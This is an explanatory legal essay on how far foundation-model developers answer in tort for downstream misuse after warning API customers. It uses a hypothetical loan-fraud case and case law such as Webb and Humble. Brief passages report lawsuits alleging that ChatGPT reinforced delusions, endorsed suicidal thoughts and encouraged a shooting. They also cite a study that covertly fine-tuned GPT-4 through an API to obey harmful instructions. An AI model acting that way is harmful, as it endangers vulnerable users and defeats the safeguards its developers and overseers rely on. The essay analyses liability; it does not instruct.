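# How far foundation model developers should answer for downstream misuse after giving warnings

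## Who is involved when a model is sold through an API

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that can serve as the base for many products. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable ones and sell other businesses access through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a request over the internet to the model, which runs on computers belonging to the developer or a cloud company and returns an answer. The customer never receives the model. It builds a product around the answers and sells it, often to another business that offers it to its own clients.

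Developers' contracts for API access include a usage policy that lists forbidden and restricted uses, and their documentation warns of things the model does badly or could do harmfully. If someone ignores these conditions and another person gets hurt, whether the developer owes anything despite its warnings is mostly a matter for tort law, which compensates people for wrongful harm. In the United States, judges have made most of that law case by case and state by state, and they have only begun to apply it to foundation models.

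### From the developer to the injured outsider

The developer has the most control over the model. Ketan Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that customers who buy API access can send inputs and receive outputs but cannot access the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. The developer chooses the training data, trains the model to refuse certain requests, and decides which capabilities to reserve for customers who prove their identity or profession. It can also scan requests for suspicious patterns and cut customers off. An API can log who asked for what, so a victim who later needs to prove that a criminal used this particular model has more evidence than if anyone could have downloaded the weights. Ramakrishnan calls such safeguards "decidedly imperfect", citing the UK AI Security Institute, a government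 testing body that by late 2025 had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

The developer knows which business holds the account and may see the text of each request, but often cannot tell who typed it or why.

Customers sometimes get access to a model through a cloud host rather than directly from its developer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service grew from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by late that year. A host runs the computers and can suspend an account, but it cannot retrain a model that someone else made. Where the host operates the API, it may be responsible for spotting abuse, and Ramakrishnan points out that not every organisation has the capacity to monitor. How much the developer learns about the customer depends on its arrangement with the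 host.

The software firm that builds the product writes the system prompt, which contains standing instructions on what role the model should play and what it should avoid. The firm connects the model to data and tools, decides what people can type, and can inspect requests before passing them on. It may also fine-tune the model by training it further on a small set of examples, which some developers allow through the API without releasing the weights. Williams and colleagues cite one study in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets weakened models' safeguards. The firm may not notice such damage because it has only partial knowledge of how the developer made the model. Williams and colleagues also cite a study that showed how to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4 covertly through an API so that it would act on harmful instructions.

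The next party is the business customer, such as a lender or a hospital. It cannot alter the model and may never see the system prompt, but it decides who may use the product and for what, and it can ask them for identification. It also learns about outcomes, such as which loans defaulted. The end user sees only what is on the screen, but chooses each request and knows its purpose. The injured outsider has none of this control or information. She may have no contract with anyone in the chain, she never saw the warning, and she may not find out that a model was involved in her loss.

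One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, makes models, runs a store for products that others build on them, and serves users directly through ChatGPT. When there are many intermediaries, the people who know what a request is for are the furthest from the people who can change the model.

### Misuse, misapplication and malfunction

Misuse is deliberate use of the model to do harm or break the law. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a novice learns to break into a crypto wallet and empty it. Misapplication is well-meant use of the model for a task it is not fit for. For example, a lender might let an assistant that drafts loan applications decide who is creditworthy, though nobody tested it for that. Williams and colleagues warn that well-intentioned users who know too little about a model can cause accidental harm in high-risk settings.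 Malfunction can happen without any mistake by the user, as when a doctor asks a medical chatbot an ordinary question and it invents plainly false information.

These categories sometimes overlap. If a developer trains its model to refuse requests for forged payslips, but a criminal gets one just by asking, the criminal has misused the model and the model has also malfunctioned. The victim's lawyers will emphasize the malfunction, and the developer's lawyers will emphasize the misuse.

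Many of the early lawsuits concern malfunction. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The suits over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University come closer to misuse, with one plaintiff alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's response that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and was not legally obliged to give a warning that might have stopped him. In these cases, OpenAI dealt directly with the users. When a model is sold through an API, one or more businesses stand between the developer and the user, and each has its own chance to prevent the harm.

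Misuse is the main concern here, followed by misapplication, because in both cases someone downstream made a choice the developer may have warned against.

### Negligence and defective products

Ramakrishnan regards negligence as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. A claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to look out for people in her position, and that it breached this duty by taking less care than a reasonable company would have taken. She must also show that the breach caused her harm and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

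To prove causation against a developer that carelessly skipped a safety test, a claimant must show both that the model hurt her and that the test would have changed the outcome, perhaps because the developer would have held back the release or added a safeguard. Ramakrishnan adds that judges often ease this burden when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

US courts recognise a general duty to take care not to cause physical harm. They recognise a duty to protect others from purely financial loss or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances, which matters a good deal for fraud.

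Products liability starts from the thing sold and asks whether it was defective. The law firm Epstein Becker Green sets out three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, like the one bottle in a batch with cracked glass.
- A design defect lies in the plan itself, which makes every copy unreasonably dangerous even when people use it as intended.
- A warning defect means that the maker knew, or should have known, of risks that it did not adequately disclose. Lawyers call this claim failure to warn.

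Liability for some of these claims is strict, which means that the victim can win without proving carelessness. Design and warning claims are less strict, because a common test for both weighs risks against benefits and is, on Ramakrishnan's reading, quite close to negligence. Products law also helps the victim by covering every business in the chain of distribution, so the software firm could be liable alongside the developer, although makers of sound component parts have their own defence.

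All this assumes that a model is a product, which is unsettled. Courts have typically viewed software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), and a person harmed by a service has to rely on negligence. But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the first major tort suit over a foundation-model chatbot, a federal trial court in Florida treated the chatbot as a product because the allegations concerned specific design features. The court also let claims proceed against an upstream technology provider, which K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) highlights and which matters to any company that sells models to other companies. The case settled in early 2026, before the ruling could be tested on appeal.

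Developers contest the "product" label. OpenAI's filings in the coordinated California cases call ChatGPT a "software based service". Google, defending a suit over a user's suicide, argues that chatbots' dynamic outputs are not suitable targets for product claims, according to Mealey's report *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). Mark Geistfeld, who teaches tort law at New York University, writes in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, *Geistfeld on When Information Functions as a Product* (2026), that courts ask whether an AI system's outputs function like a tangible product. He says neither the cases nor the commentary has explained why tangibility should affect which liability rule applies.

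Warnings matter whichever label a court applies. Negligence law has its own duty to warn. In the drug case *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court described a continuum from a warning, to a stronger warning, to taking the product off the market.

### The loan assistant

In a hypothetical case, a developer sells API access to a software firm, which builds an assistant that helps people fill in loan applications. The firm sells the assistant to lenders, who offer it to their applicants. A fraud ring uses it to write false applications in the names of real people without their knowledge. The lenders lose the money they lend, and the people the ring impersonated find debts on their records that they never took on. The developer had forbidden fraud in its usage policy and had warned that the model can produce convincing false documents.

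This case is hard because the assistant wrote a persuasive loan application, which is what the software firm built it to do. Without information about the applicant or her employer, the model may be unable to distinguish a false application from a true one. The developer might notice the same phrases recurring across hundreds of requests, and the software firm might notice one account applying under forty names. The lender could have checked who was applying before it paid.

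The gap in the law of duty also matters here, because the lenders lost only money, and the people whose names the ring used suffered financial trouble and distress. In a footnote to his crypto-wallet example, Ramakrishnan says that if the novice had broken into a bank and taken a customer's funds, the rule on economic loss might complicate recovery. The same rule could defeat a negligence claim against the developer here before a court considers its warning. He wants courts to widen the duty for models whose own behaviour resembles serious human wrongdoing, such as a sales agent that defrauds a consumer. This might not help the lenders, because here humans committed the fraud and the model only wrote the text.

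If a court does consider the warning, many people will feel that a toolmaker who sold something lawful and useful, and said plainly what it must not be used for, has done its part, because the criminal chose the crime. Courts have often agreed in tort cases, holding, for instance, that car dealers need not find out whether their customers have valid driving licences. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that its developer cannot foresee every abuse or easily insure against it. A developer that had to pay for each abuse would also have reason to make the model refuse honest people. Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher and entrepreneur, would confine liability to specific applications and exclude the general models they are built on, which in the loan case would place liability on the software firm. OpenAI makes a related argument in the Florida State litigation, that chatbots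 are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, as Law360 reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

Others will feel just as strongly that a warning should not excuse the party best able to prevent a harm. The warning took the developer almost no effort, the fraud ring was never going to heed it, and the victims never read it. Unlike a hammer maker, who loses sight of the hammer once it is sold, the developer keeps the model on computers that it or its host controls, can inspect the requests, and can quickly stop serving an account. Several US senators from both parties drew on this intuition in autumn 2026, when they pressed for civil and criminal liability for the makers as well as the users of advanced models. They argued that this would give the companies more incentive to prevent harm, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants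 Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

Ramakrishnan thinks it highly implausible that a developer should be liable simply because its release made a crime possible, but he calls the position that developers should never be liable for misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible". He leaves open how far liability should go between those extremes. In the loan case, much depends on whether anyone watching the requests could have told the fraud ring from the honest applicants, and what it would have cost to try.

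## Decide who must be warned

In the loan case, the developer warned only the software firm that bought access, not the lenders, their applicants or the people whose names the fraud ring used. Courts have argued for decades over whether a supplier that warns only its direct buyer has done enough, mostly in cases about chemicals, drugs and machinery. Those cases are the best guide available because courts had adopted no general duty for AI developers by early 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026).

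### When a supplier can rely on the buyer

The usual starting point is section 388 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a 1965 summary of US tort law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Many courts have adopted this section. It says that someone who supplies a thing for others to use is liable for physical harm if he has reason to know it is likely to be dangerous, has no reason to believe the users will realise this, and fails to take reasonable care to tell them. He owes this care to everyone he should expect to use the thing, including people who did not buy it from him.

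The drafters dealt with the supplier who tells only the buyer in an explanatory note, comment n, which the Texas Supreme Court's *Humble Sand & Gravel, Inc. v. Gomez* (2004) quotes at length. They treated informing the buyer as merely a means of informing the users. What matters is whether it gives "a reasonable assurance that the information will reach those whose safety depends" on it. They thought it impossible to write rules for every case, but they named several things to weigh:

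- **The danger.** If ignorant use could cause only trivial harm, the supplier may trust an ordinary buyer about whom it knows nothing bad. It must do more as the possible harm becomes more serious or more likely.
- **The buyer's reliability.** A supplier should expect its warning to go astray if it knows that the buyer is careless, or that the buyer profits from keeping users ignorant.
- **The burden of warning users directly.** Often this is slight. But even a supplier with no practical way to reach users may have to pay for the harm if it chose a messenger it had reason to distrust.

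The Restatement (Third), published in 1998, keeps the same approach and sets a standard of what is reasonable in the circumstances. The American Law Institute reports that Utah's highest court has also adopted that standard.

In a California case about ski bindings, a supplier met the test. The maker knew that its bindings did not release properly with certain untreated plastic boots. It told a rental shop how to recognise and treat those boots, but did not warn individual skiers, one of whom fell and sued. The court sided with the maker because the maker had no effective way to reach skiers and the shop had its own legal duty to warn its customers.

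*Humble* shows how this can go wrong. Humble, a family business with eight employees, sold crushed flint to companies that used it to blast steel clean. Blasting releases silica dust, which can cause silicosis, an incurable and sometimes fatal lung disease. The companies had known about the danger for decades, but most of their workers had not. One worker, Raymond Gomez, noticed the warning on Humble's bags and asked his foreman about it, who told him he would be all right if he wore his hood and mask. Gomez developed silicosis, and a jury found Humble liable.

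Humble argued that it could leave the warning to employers, since the law already required them to warn their workers. The Texas Supreme Court rejected this as far too broad, because it would excuse every supplier from ever warning a customer's employees. The evidence also showed that employers in this trade often ignored the safety rules. But the court overturned the award of about $2 million and ordered a new trial, because nobody had shown that suppliers' warnings could effectively reach workers across the industry. In *Getting the Sand out of the Eyes of the Law*, Schwartz, Behrens and Crouse (2006) argued for a clear rule that sand suppliers have no duty to warn these workers, because employers were better placed to do so and should bear the cost of their own carelessness.

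A contract that obliges the software firm to pass on warnings is useful evidence for the developer, much like the rental shop's legal duty. It is much weaker evidence if the developer has reason to know that firms in that line of business routinely ignore the obligation.

### The learned intermediary rule

The rule is more generous to makers of prescription drugs, who generally meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor, even if the patient never hears about a side effect. In *Saray Perez, et al. v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc., et al* (1999), the New Jersey Supreme Court quoted Judge John Minor Wisdom's classic explanation that the doctor's choice rests on "a knowledge of both patient and palliative". The doctor knows what the drug does and who will take it, and weighs the benefits against the dangers for that person.

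The New Jersey judges listed four premises behind the rule. Courts did not want to undermine patients' trust in their doctors. In an era when people assumed that doctors knew best, doctors made the decision and told patients what they needed to know. Manufacturers had no effective way to talk to patients. Drug risks were too complicated for most patients to understand from a leaflet.

Courts have made exceptions where these premises fail. A federal appeals court held in 1968 that a polio vaccine maker had to warn recipients itself, because no doctor weighed the risks for each person at a mass vaccination clinic. Massachusetts' highest court required the same of oral contraceptive makers in 1985, reasoning that women often chose the pill themselves and saw the prescribing doctor only once a year. The Restatement (Third) states the exception generally, requiring a drug maker to warn patients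 when it has reason to know that doctors will not be in a position to reduce the risk.

In *Perez*, the court extended this thinking to advertising. Wyeth sold Norplant, a contraceptive implanted under the skin of the arm. According to the women who sued, the company promoted it heavily on television and in magazines such as *Glamour* and *Cosmopolitan*, praising its convenience without mentioning that removal could be painful and leave scars. The court held that a company that markets a drug directly to patients can be liable to them if its advertising fails to warn adequately. Drug companies had spent $1.3 billion on consumer advertising in 1998, so they could not easily claim that they had no way to reach patients. Doctors were not reliably warning patients either. In a 1997 government survey of 1,000 patients, only a third had heard from their doctors about dangerous side effects of drugs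 they were taking.

Even under this ruling, a company that follows the federal regulator's rules on warnings is presumed to have done enough, though a patient can try to rebut that presumption. Two judges dissented, arguing that New Jersey's legislature had already adopted the learned intermediary rule by statute. A federal appeals court applying Texas law kept the rule for the same contraceptive. Shook, Hardy & Bacon (2007), a law firm that defends manufacturers, could still find no other court that had refused the rule because of direct advertising.

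Still, the reasoning fits some developers well. If a developer advertises its model to the public, or encourages software firms to put the model's name on their products to attract users, it will have a harder time arguing that it can speak only to the firms.

### Users who should already know

Sometimes no warning is necessary because the user should already know about the danger. William Johnson, a certified air-conditioning technician, sued an equipment maker over his lung disease. The maker had not warned him that a common refrigerant can break down into toxic phosgene gas when technicians heat pipes containing it. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the Supreme Court of California ruled against him because technicians had generally known of the danger for decades and his certification required him to understand it. Johnson said he had read the refrigerant's safety sheet and not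 realised he should avoid heating it, but this made no difference because the test is what trained people in the trade should know.

The judges justified such a strict test by saying that a manufacturer cannot find out which technicians have forgotten their training, and that people would stop reading warnings if manufacturers had to warn everyone about everything.

This sophisticated user rule depends on what the injured person knew or should have known about the risk. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1244. Affirmative Defense* (2023), a standard jury instruction, requires the defendant to prove that the person had or should have had this knowledge because of her training, experience or position. Arnold & Porter expect AI companies to use a version of this defense, especially when the user had long experience with the system or the system displayed a disclaimer that it was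 not giving professional advice.

This defense should work best when experts misapply a model. A lender's data scientist who uses a drafting assistant to score borrowers ought to know that nobody has tested it for that. The defense works less well for the many people who build products on models without any compulsory training or exam, because there is no agreed body of knowledge that a court could assume they have. It does not defeat a claim by someone whom a fraud ring impersonated, because she never used the model.

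### Webb v. Special Electric

The separate "sophisticated intermediary" rule covers cases where the buyer is knowledgeable but the people further down the supply chain are not. The leading California decision is the state Supreme Court's *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016).

In the 1970s, Special Electric arranged sales of crocidolite, the most toxic kind of asbestos, from a South African mine to Johns-Manville, the largest US maker of asbestos products. Johns-Manville's cement pipe contained traces of crocidolite because the company made it with recycled scraps of other products. The pipe passed through a distributor to a supply company where William Webb worked in the warehouse and drove a truck. He handled the dusty pipe, which carried no warning, between 1969 and 1979. In 2011, doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that asbestos causes.

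The jury put 49 per cent of the fault on Johns-Manville, 18 per cent on Special Electric and 33 per cent on others. It awarded $900,000 against Special Electric, according to *California adopts sophisticated intermediary doctrine* (La Fetra, 2016). The trial judge threw out the verdict, reasoning that Special Electric did not need to warn such an expert buyer. California's highest court disagreed and let the verdict stand.

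The court accepted that a supplier can sometimes leave warnings to its buyer. The supplier must prove that it either adequately warned the buyer or knew that the buyer was, or should have been, aware of the specific danger. It must also prove that it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn the people who would later encounter the product.

Special Electric failed on both. Johns-Manville knew a great deal about asbestos, but no evidence established that it knew how much worse crocidolite was than other kinds, and at least one Special Electric salesman had told customers that crocidolite was safer. Special Electric never tried to show that it had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. Even if it had, the jury could have found that reliance unreasonable, since a former employee testified that Johns-Manville had not warned its own workers before the mid-1970s.

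The Supreme Court of California also explained how to judge reliance. When the danger is extreme, a supplier may have to ask how the buyer warns people. A court will consider what a reasonable supplier would have known about the buyer, including whether warnings would hurt the buyer's sales. A buyer's own legal duty to warn counts in the supplier's favour, but the supplier cannot ignore facts suggesting that the buyer will neglect that duty. Direct proof of reliance can be hard to find years later, so a jury may infer reliance from how the companies dealt with each other.

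Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye agreed with the result but thought the rule too lenient. Warning a direct buyer costs almost nothing, she wrote, so a supplier should have to do it unless it knows that the buyer is actually aware of the danger. Otherwise each company in a chain could assume that the next one already knew, and none would give a warning. She also doubted that raw material suppliers were still as cut off from end users as the majority supposed, because information technology might let them identify and contact the people at risk.

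Her objection is especially strong for developers, who already send their customers documentation and can email every account holder. A developer that skipped a serious warning because the customer "should have known" might win under the majority's rule, but it would take a large risk to save little effort. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *California Adopts the Sophisticated Intermediary Doctrine* (2016) that the holding could apply to many kinds of component supplier, but called it "hardly a free pass".

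### Three customers

If a developer wants to rely on an API customer to pass on a warning, what the developer needs to show depends heavily on who the customer is.

#### A hospital or bank with expert staff

A hospital buys access to a model that summarizes patients' records for its doctors. The developer's tests show that the model occasionally leaves out a drug allergy. The hospital's specialists know that AI models make mistakes, but after *Webb* this general knowledge may not be enough, just as Johns-Manville's general knowledge of asbestos was not. The developer's best evidence that the hospital knew of the allergy problem would be a message describing it to a named person there, or a report of the hospital staff's own tests for it. A bank's validation report on its own test of a model could serve the same purpose.

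The developer then has to show why it expected the doctors to hear about the problem. It could point to the hospital's training slides, or to a notice beside each summary telling doctors to check allergies in the full record. The developer should ask to see the slides or notice before launch, because a missed allergy can kill. The California judges left open how their rule applies to a buyer's own employees, but *Humble* suggests that a court would want more than the fact that employers are supposed to train their staff.

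This arrangement nearly fits the learned intermediary rule, because a doctor who knows the patient reads each summary and can correct it. If the hospital later lets patients query the same tool at home, the arrangement starts to resemble the mass vaccination clinic, and the developer would need evidence that the patients themselves get a warning.

#### A two-person start-up

Two programmers use a foundation model to build an app that tells people which over-the-counter medicines they can safely combine. Neither has medical training or experience with the model. The model's developer cannot treat them as experts, so it has to warn them, in words they will understand, that the model may miss dangerous combinations.

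The developer also has reason to wonder whether the app's founders will pass the warning on to users, since a prominent notice that the answers could be dangerously wrong would put off customers. Useful evidence would include the founders' description of the app when they signed up, a contract term requiring a notice to users, and a screenshot showing that the notice appeared. If a founder emailed support to ask how to hide the notice and the developer did nothing, that email would badly damage the developer's case.

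Developers with thousands of small customers do not have to check every app. Under comment n, a developer could reasonably trust the same two founders without any inquiry if their app suggested recipes for leftovers. The developer can use customers' descriptions of their products to identify those that could seriously hurt someone. If a customer lies about its product, the developer's reliance may still be reasonable, unless it had other information that should have made it suspicious.

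#### A reseller with unknown customers

A reseller buys access to a model in bulk and sells it to firms without telling the developer who they are. These firms may be hospitals or start-ups, so the developer cannot argue that they were too expert to need a warning. The warning must also be passed on twice, from the reseller to the firm and from the firm to its users.

The developer would want a contract that requires the reseller to pass on the warnings and to make its customers do the same. It would also want proof that this happens, such as delivery records, a breakdown of customers by type of business, and occasional checks on a sample of finished products. If the reseller refuses to provide any of this, its promise alone is weak evidence that warnings about anything dangerous will be passed on.

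The developer might argue that it could not warn people it could not identify. Suppliers of bulk chemicals have often won with that argument, because buyers repackage the chemicals and a label on the tank truck never reaches the user. The ski-binding maker won partly on the same ground. But it had a rental shop it could trust, whereas under comment n a supplier that relies on an unreliable messenger may be liable even when it has no alternative. The developer also has more options than a chemical company. It could attach a notice to the model's answers, although downstream software could remove it, or it could require the reseller to forward notices to every account. The developer also agreed to let the reseller keep its customers' names secret, which makes its complaint that it did not know them less sympathetic.

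### How far a software firm resembles a doctor

The RISE Act, a federal bill, would write the learned intermediary idea into law for AI. Comparing software firms to doctors is appealing because both stand between a complicated product and the people who use it.

But a doctor decides for one patient, whereas a software firm writes its instructions in advance for thousands of strangers. A doctor has also studied how drugs work and can draw on clinical evidence about the one she prescribes. A software firm may know much less about the model than the developer does, especially if it sees few of the developer's test results. Even the developer's knowledge has gaps. Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025), which is about drug makers whose products reach patients through medical AI, points out that neither doctors nor manufacturers can explain how such systems reach their conclusions.

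Ramakrishnan observes that society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models, and worries that the threat of liability will discourage them from investigating and disclosing those risks. A rule that protects developers only if they tell customers what they know would at least give them a reason to disclose. That reason would be weaker if developers could avoid liability by showing that the customer was generally sophisticated.

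Developers can reasonably reply that the software firm knows its own users far better than they can. The firm knows whether it is selling to nurses or teenagers, and what they are trying to do. A warning from the developer to everyone would have to cover every possible product, and most people would learn to click past it. The Restatement (Third) makes a similar point about raw materials, where a broad duty to warn would force suppliers to become experts in "a multitude of different end-products". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups argued in *Webb* that the duty should rest with whoever is in the "best position" to give an effective warning.

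This argument is persuasive about who should write the notice that users see. But the developer must still tell the firm what could go wrong, because the firm cannot explain a weakness it doesn't know about. For misapplication, then, the developer should describe the model's dangers to the firm in specific terms, and the firm should turn that description into advice that suits its users. The developer should be able to rely on the firm to do this unless it has reason to think the firm isn't.

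Misuse is harder to fit into these rules because the user does the harm. A warning would not have stopped the fraud ring in the loan case, and the people it impersonated had no application to check. Most of the cases here involve someone who could have protected himself if he had known more. Gomez, for example, said he would have refused the job.

The lenders, by contrast, could have checked applicants' identities more carefully if someone had told them how easily the assistant produces convincing applications in other people's names. This would also have protected the people whose names the ring used. But the developer gave its warning to the software firm, which was trying to sell the assistant to lenders and so had a reason to say little about fraud. Under comment n, the developer should have doubted, because of that conflict of interest, that the firm would pass the warning on. The developer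 could have asked the firm to show what it told lenders, or published a notice addressed to them. If it did neither, it would struggle to argue that it reasonably relied on the firm, though the lenders would still have to overcome the limits on recovering purely financial losses.

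## Judge whether the warning was good enough

Suppose the developer in the loan case had written directly to the lenders that its model can produce convincing false documents. A lender that then lost money could still argue that the message contained too little information to act on. The legal standard is what a reasonable supplier would have told these particular readers, and in most US cases a jury decides whether the warning met it.

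### What courts look for

The Restatement (Third) treats a product as defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks and their absence made it "not reasonably safe". It advises courts to consider what the warning covered, how strongly it expressed the danger, who its readers were likely to be, and whether they could understand it, but it gives no formula for deciding whether a warning was adequate.

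A warning can be inadequate because it leaves out one word. In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1985), Massachusetts' highest court required makers of birth control pills to warn women directly. Ortho's leaflet mentioned abnormal blood clotting that could be fatal, but not strokes. Carole MacDonald had a stroke, and testified that she would not have taken the pill if she had known of that risk. The court restored the jury's verdict in her favour.

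The developer's message to the lenders looks weak by this standard. A lender could act on a message explaining that the assistant will write a complete, consistent application in a real person's name from a few stolen details, and that staff can't spot such an application by reading it.

Users also have to see the warning in time. The law firm Arnold & Porter, writing for companies that defend against these claims, expects AI cases to turn on how visible and well timed a warning was and how often the company repeated it. A warning in the terms of service may not be enough. The firm suggests warning people at moments of heightened risk and again during long sessions.

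More detail does not always make a warning better. In *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988), a federal appeals court rejected a claim that the labels on propane cylinders should have explained more. The judges reasoned that the main drawback of a longer label is the effort of reading it, not the expense of printing it. A developer that lists two hundred weaknesses in no particular order may hide the one that matters to a lender.

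### Whether anyone would have acted on it

A victim must also show that a better warning would have prevented the harm, which is hard because nobody can observe what she would have done. Some states apply a "heeding presumption", under which the court assumes that the user would have followed an adequate warning unless the defendant produces evidence that she would not. Texas and New Jersey have adopted versions of it. California has not, so a claimant there has to prove this herself.

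The defendant can rebut the presumption. In *Technical Chemical Co. v. Jacobs* (1972), the Texas Supreme Court listed evidence that might do so, such as proof that the user was illiterate, drunk or careless. For an API customer, the best evidence is probably how the customer treated earlier notices. If a lender tightened its identity checks after the developer's last two fraud bulletins, a jury could easily believe that it would have acted on a third. If nobody at the lender opened those bulletins, the developer has a good argument that the lender would have ignored a third as well.

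Sometimes the person who needed to act was not the person who got hurt. New Jersey's highest court addressed this in *Coffman v. Keene Corp.* (1993), an asbestos case in which an employer stood between the manufacturer and the worker. It held that the manufacturer could rebut the presumption by showing that the employer would have ignored a proper warning and prevented its workers from protecting themselves. Someone the fraud ring impersonated could try a similar argument about the lender, though no court seems to have extended the rule that far.

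### Where developers put their warnings

Developers warn people in at least four places, and each reaches a different reader.

| Place | Likely reader | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service and usage policy | The customer's lawyers, usually once | Forbidden uses and the division of legal risk | Rarely describes how the model fails at a task |
| System card, a report on a model's tests that the developer publishes at release | Researchers and risk staff at large customers | Test results and known weaknesses | Describes the model, not the customer's product |
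| API documentation | Programmers building the product | Limits of a particular function and ways to design around them | Programmers may not tell anyone else |
| Notice in the product | The end user, at the moment of use | A short instruction about the answer on screen | People stop noticing it, and the software firm controls it |

The last row causes the most trouble when a developer sells through an API. OpenAI shows ChatGPT users a line saying that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. But people who use another firm's product built on the API see no warning unless that firm adds one or the model includes one in its answer.

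Models have largely stopped including disclaimers, at least in answers to medical questions. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 questions of the kind patients type into search engines to models from five developers. They submitted each question three times through the models' APIs. They counted a disclaimer only if the model said explicitly that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. Telling the patient to see a doctor did not count. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 per cent for the 2022 model to 0.97 per cent for the 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never included one.

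That decline is measured from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which used disclaimers unevenly. It added them to 80.7 per cent of its answers about mental health but only 0.3 per cent of those about medication safety and drug interactions. The two-person start-up with the medicines app could therefore never have relied on the model to warn its users.

Sharma and colleagues also tested models on 1,500 medical images and reported that warning rates fell from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their own results for individual models, which average about 10 per cent for that year because Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still warned often. Warnings on images declined by either figure, but by less than the headline result suggests.

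One study found that models with more accurate image diagnoses tended to include fewer disclaimers. The researchers consider this dangerous because an accurate model still makes some mistakes, and its users have less reason to expect them. Developers might answer that a disclaimer on every reply trains people to ignore disclaimers. The study cannot settle this, because it counted disclaimers without testing whether they changed anyone's behavior.

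### What disclaimers do to readers

Kıyak and colleagues tested the usual warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. They gave medical students diagnostic problems with advice from ChatGPT and showed the warning to only some of them. It made no significant difference to whether students took the advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews this trial and several others on how people react to AI errors.

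The same review covers an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), in which 400 people answered logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated quantities from pictures. They answered each question alone, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice, some saw uncertain passages highlighted, and some saw advice that left them to work out the final answer. These changes made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but did not generally make them better at telling wrong advice from right. If a disclaimer led a lender's staff to distrust every application, they would turn away honest borrowers as well as fraudsters.

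Warnings inside the answer seem to work better. Kim and colleagues, in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The first-person wording reduced reliance on wrong answers but did not eliminate it.

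Showing people where the problem might be also helps. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Spatharioti and colleagues had people research consumer products with either an AI search tool or a traditional search engine. Those with the AI tool tended to accept its first answer, even on hard tasks where it was often wrong. In a second experiment, the researchers coloured the parts of the answer in which the model had low confidence, and people caught many more of the errors. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier work finding that sources can also help people reject wrong answers, whereas explanations make people rely on the answer more.

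Most of these experiments used volunteers with little at stake, and several used models that developers have since replaced. Loan officers who see the same notice four hundred times a week might respond to it less than the volunteers did, or more if their bonuses depended on catching fraud.

Both sides in a lawsuit could use this research. The victim would argue that the developer should have known its generic notice would not work and that better options existed. The developer would argue that if people ignore notices, a better notice would not have prevented the harm. The developer's argument is weakest where the alternative was a cue attached to the doubtful answer, because there is better evidence that such cues work. Developers have a commercial reason to avoid effective cues, however. *Is That Clear?* notes that interventions that make people stop and think can reduce overreliance,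 but that users rate them less favourably.

### "May make mistakes" and a measured failure rate

A notice that a model may make mistakes is true of every model, so it doesn't help a buyer choose between them or decide what to check. It can leave out large differences in how often models guess when they don't know a fact, which the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures with its AA-Omniscience test. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59 per cent of the questions it could not answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) put the rate at 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

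These figures describe how GPT-6.2 Astra responds when it does not know the answer. They leave out every question it got right, so they do not mean that 59 per cent of its answers are wrong. A firm building a tool that answers questions about loan rules would want these figures, because inventing a rule does more damage than admitting ignorance.

But a hospital can't learn much from a general test of factual knowledge about whether a model will leave out an allergy when it summarizes a patient's record. The developer would need to report something like "In 2,000 test summaries of records that listed a drug allergy, the model omitted the allergy from 14, and in 11 of those cases the allergy appeared only in a scanned letter." Doctors who read that would know to check the scanned letters themselves.

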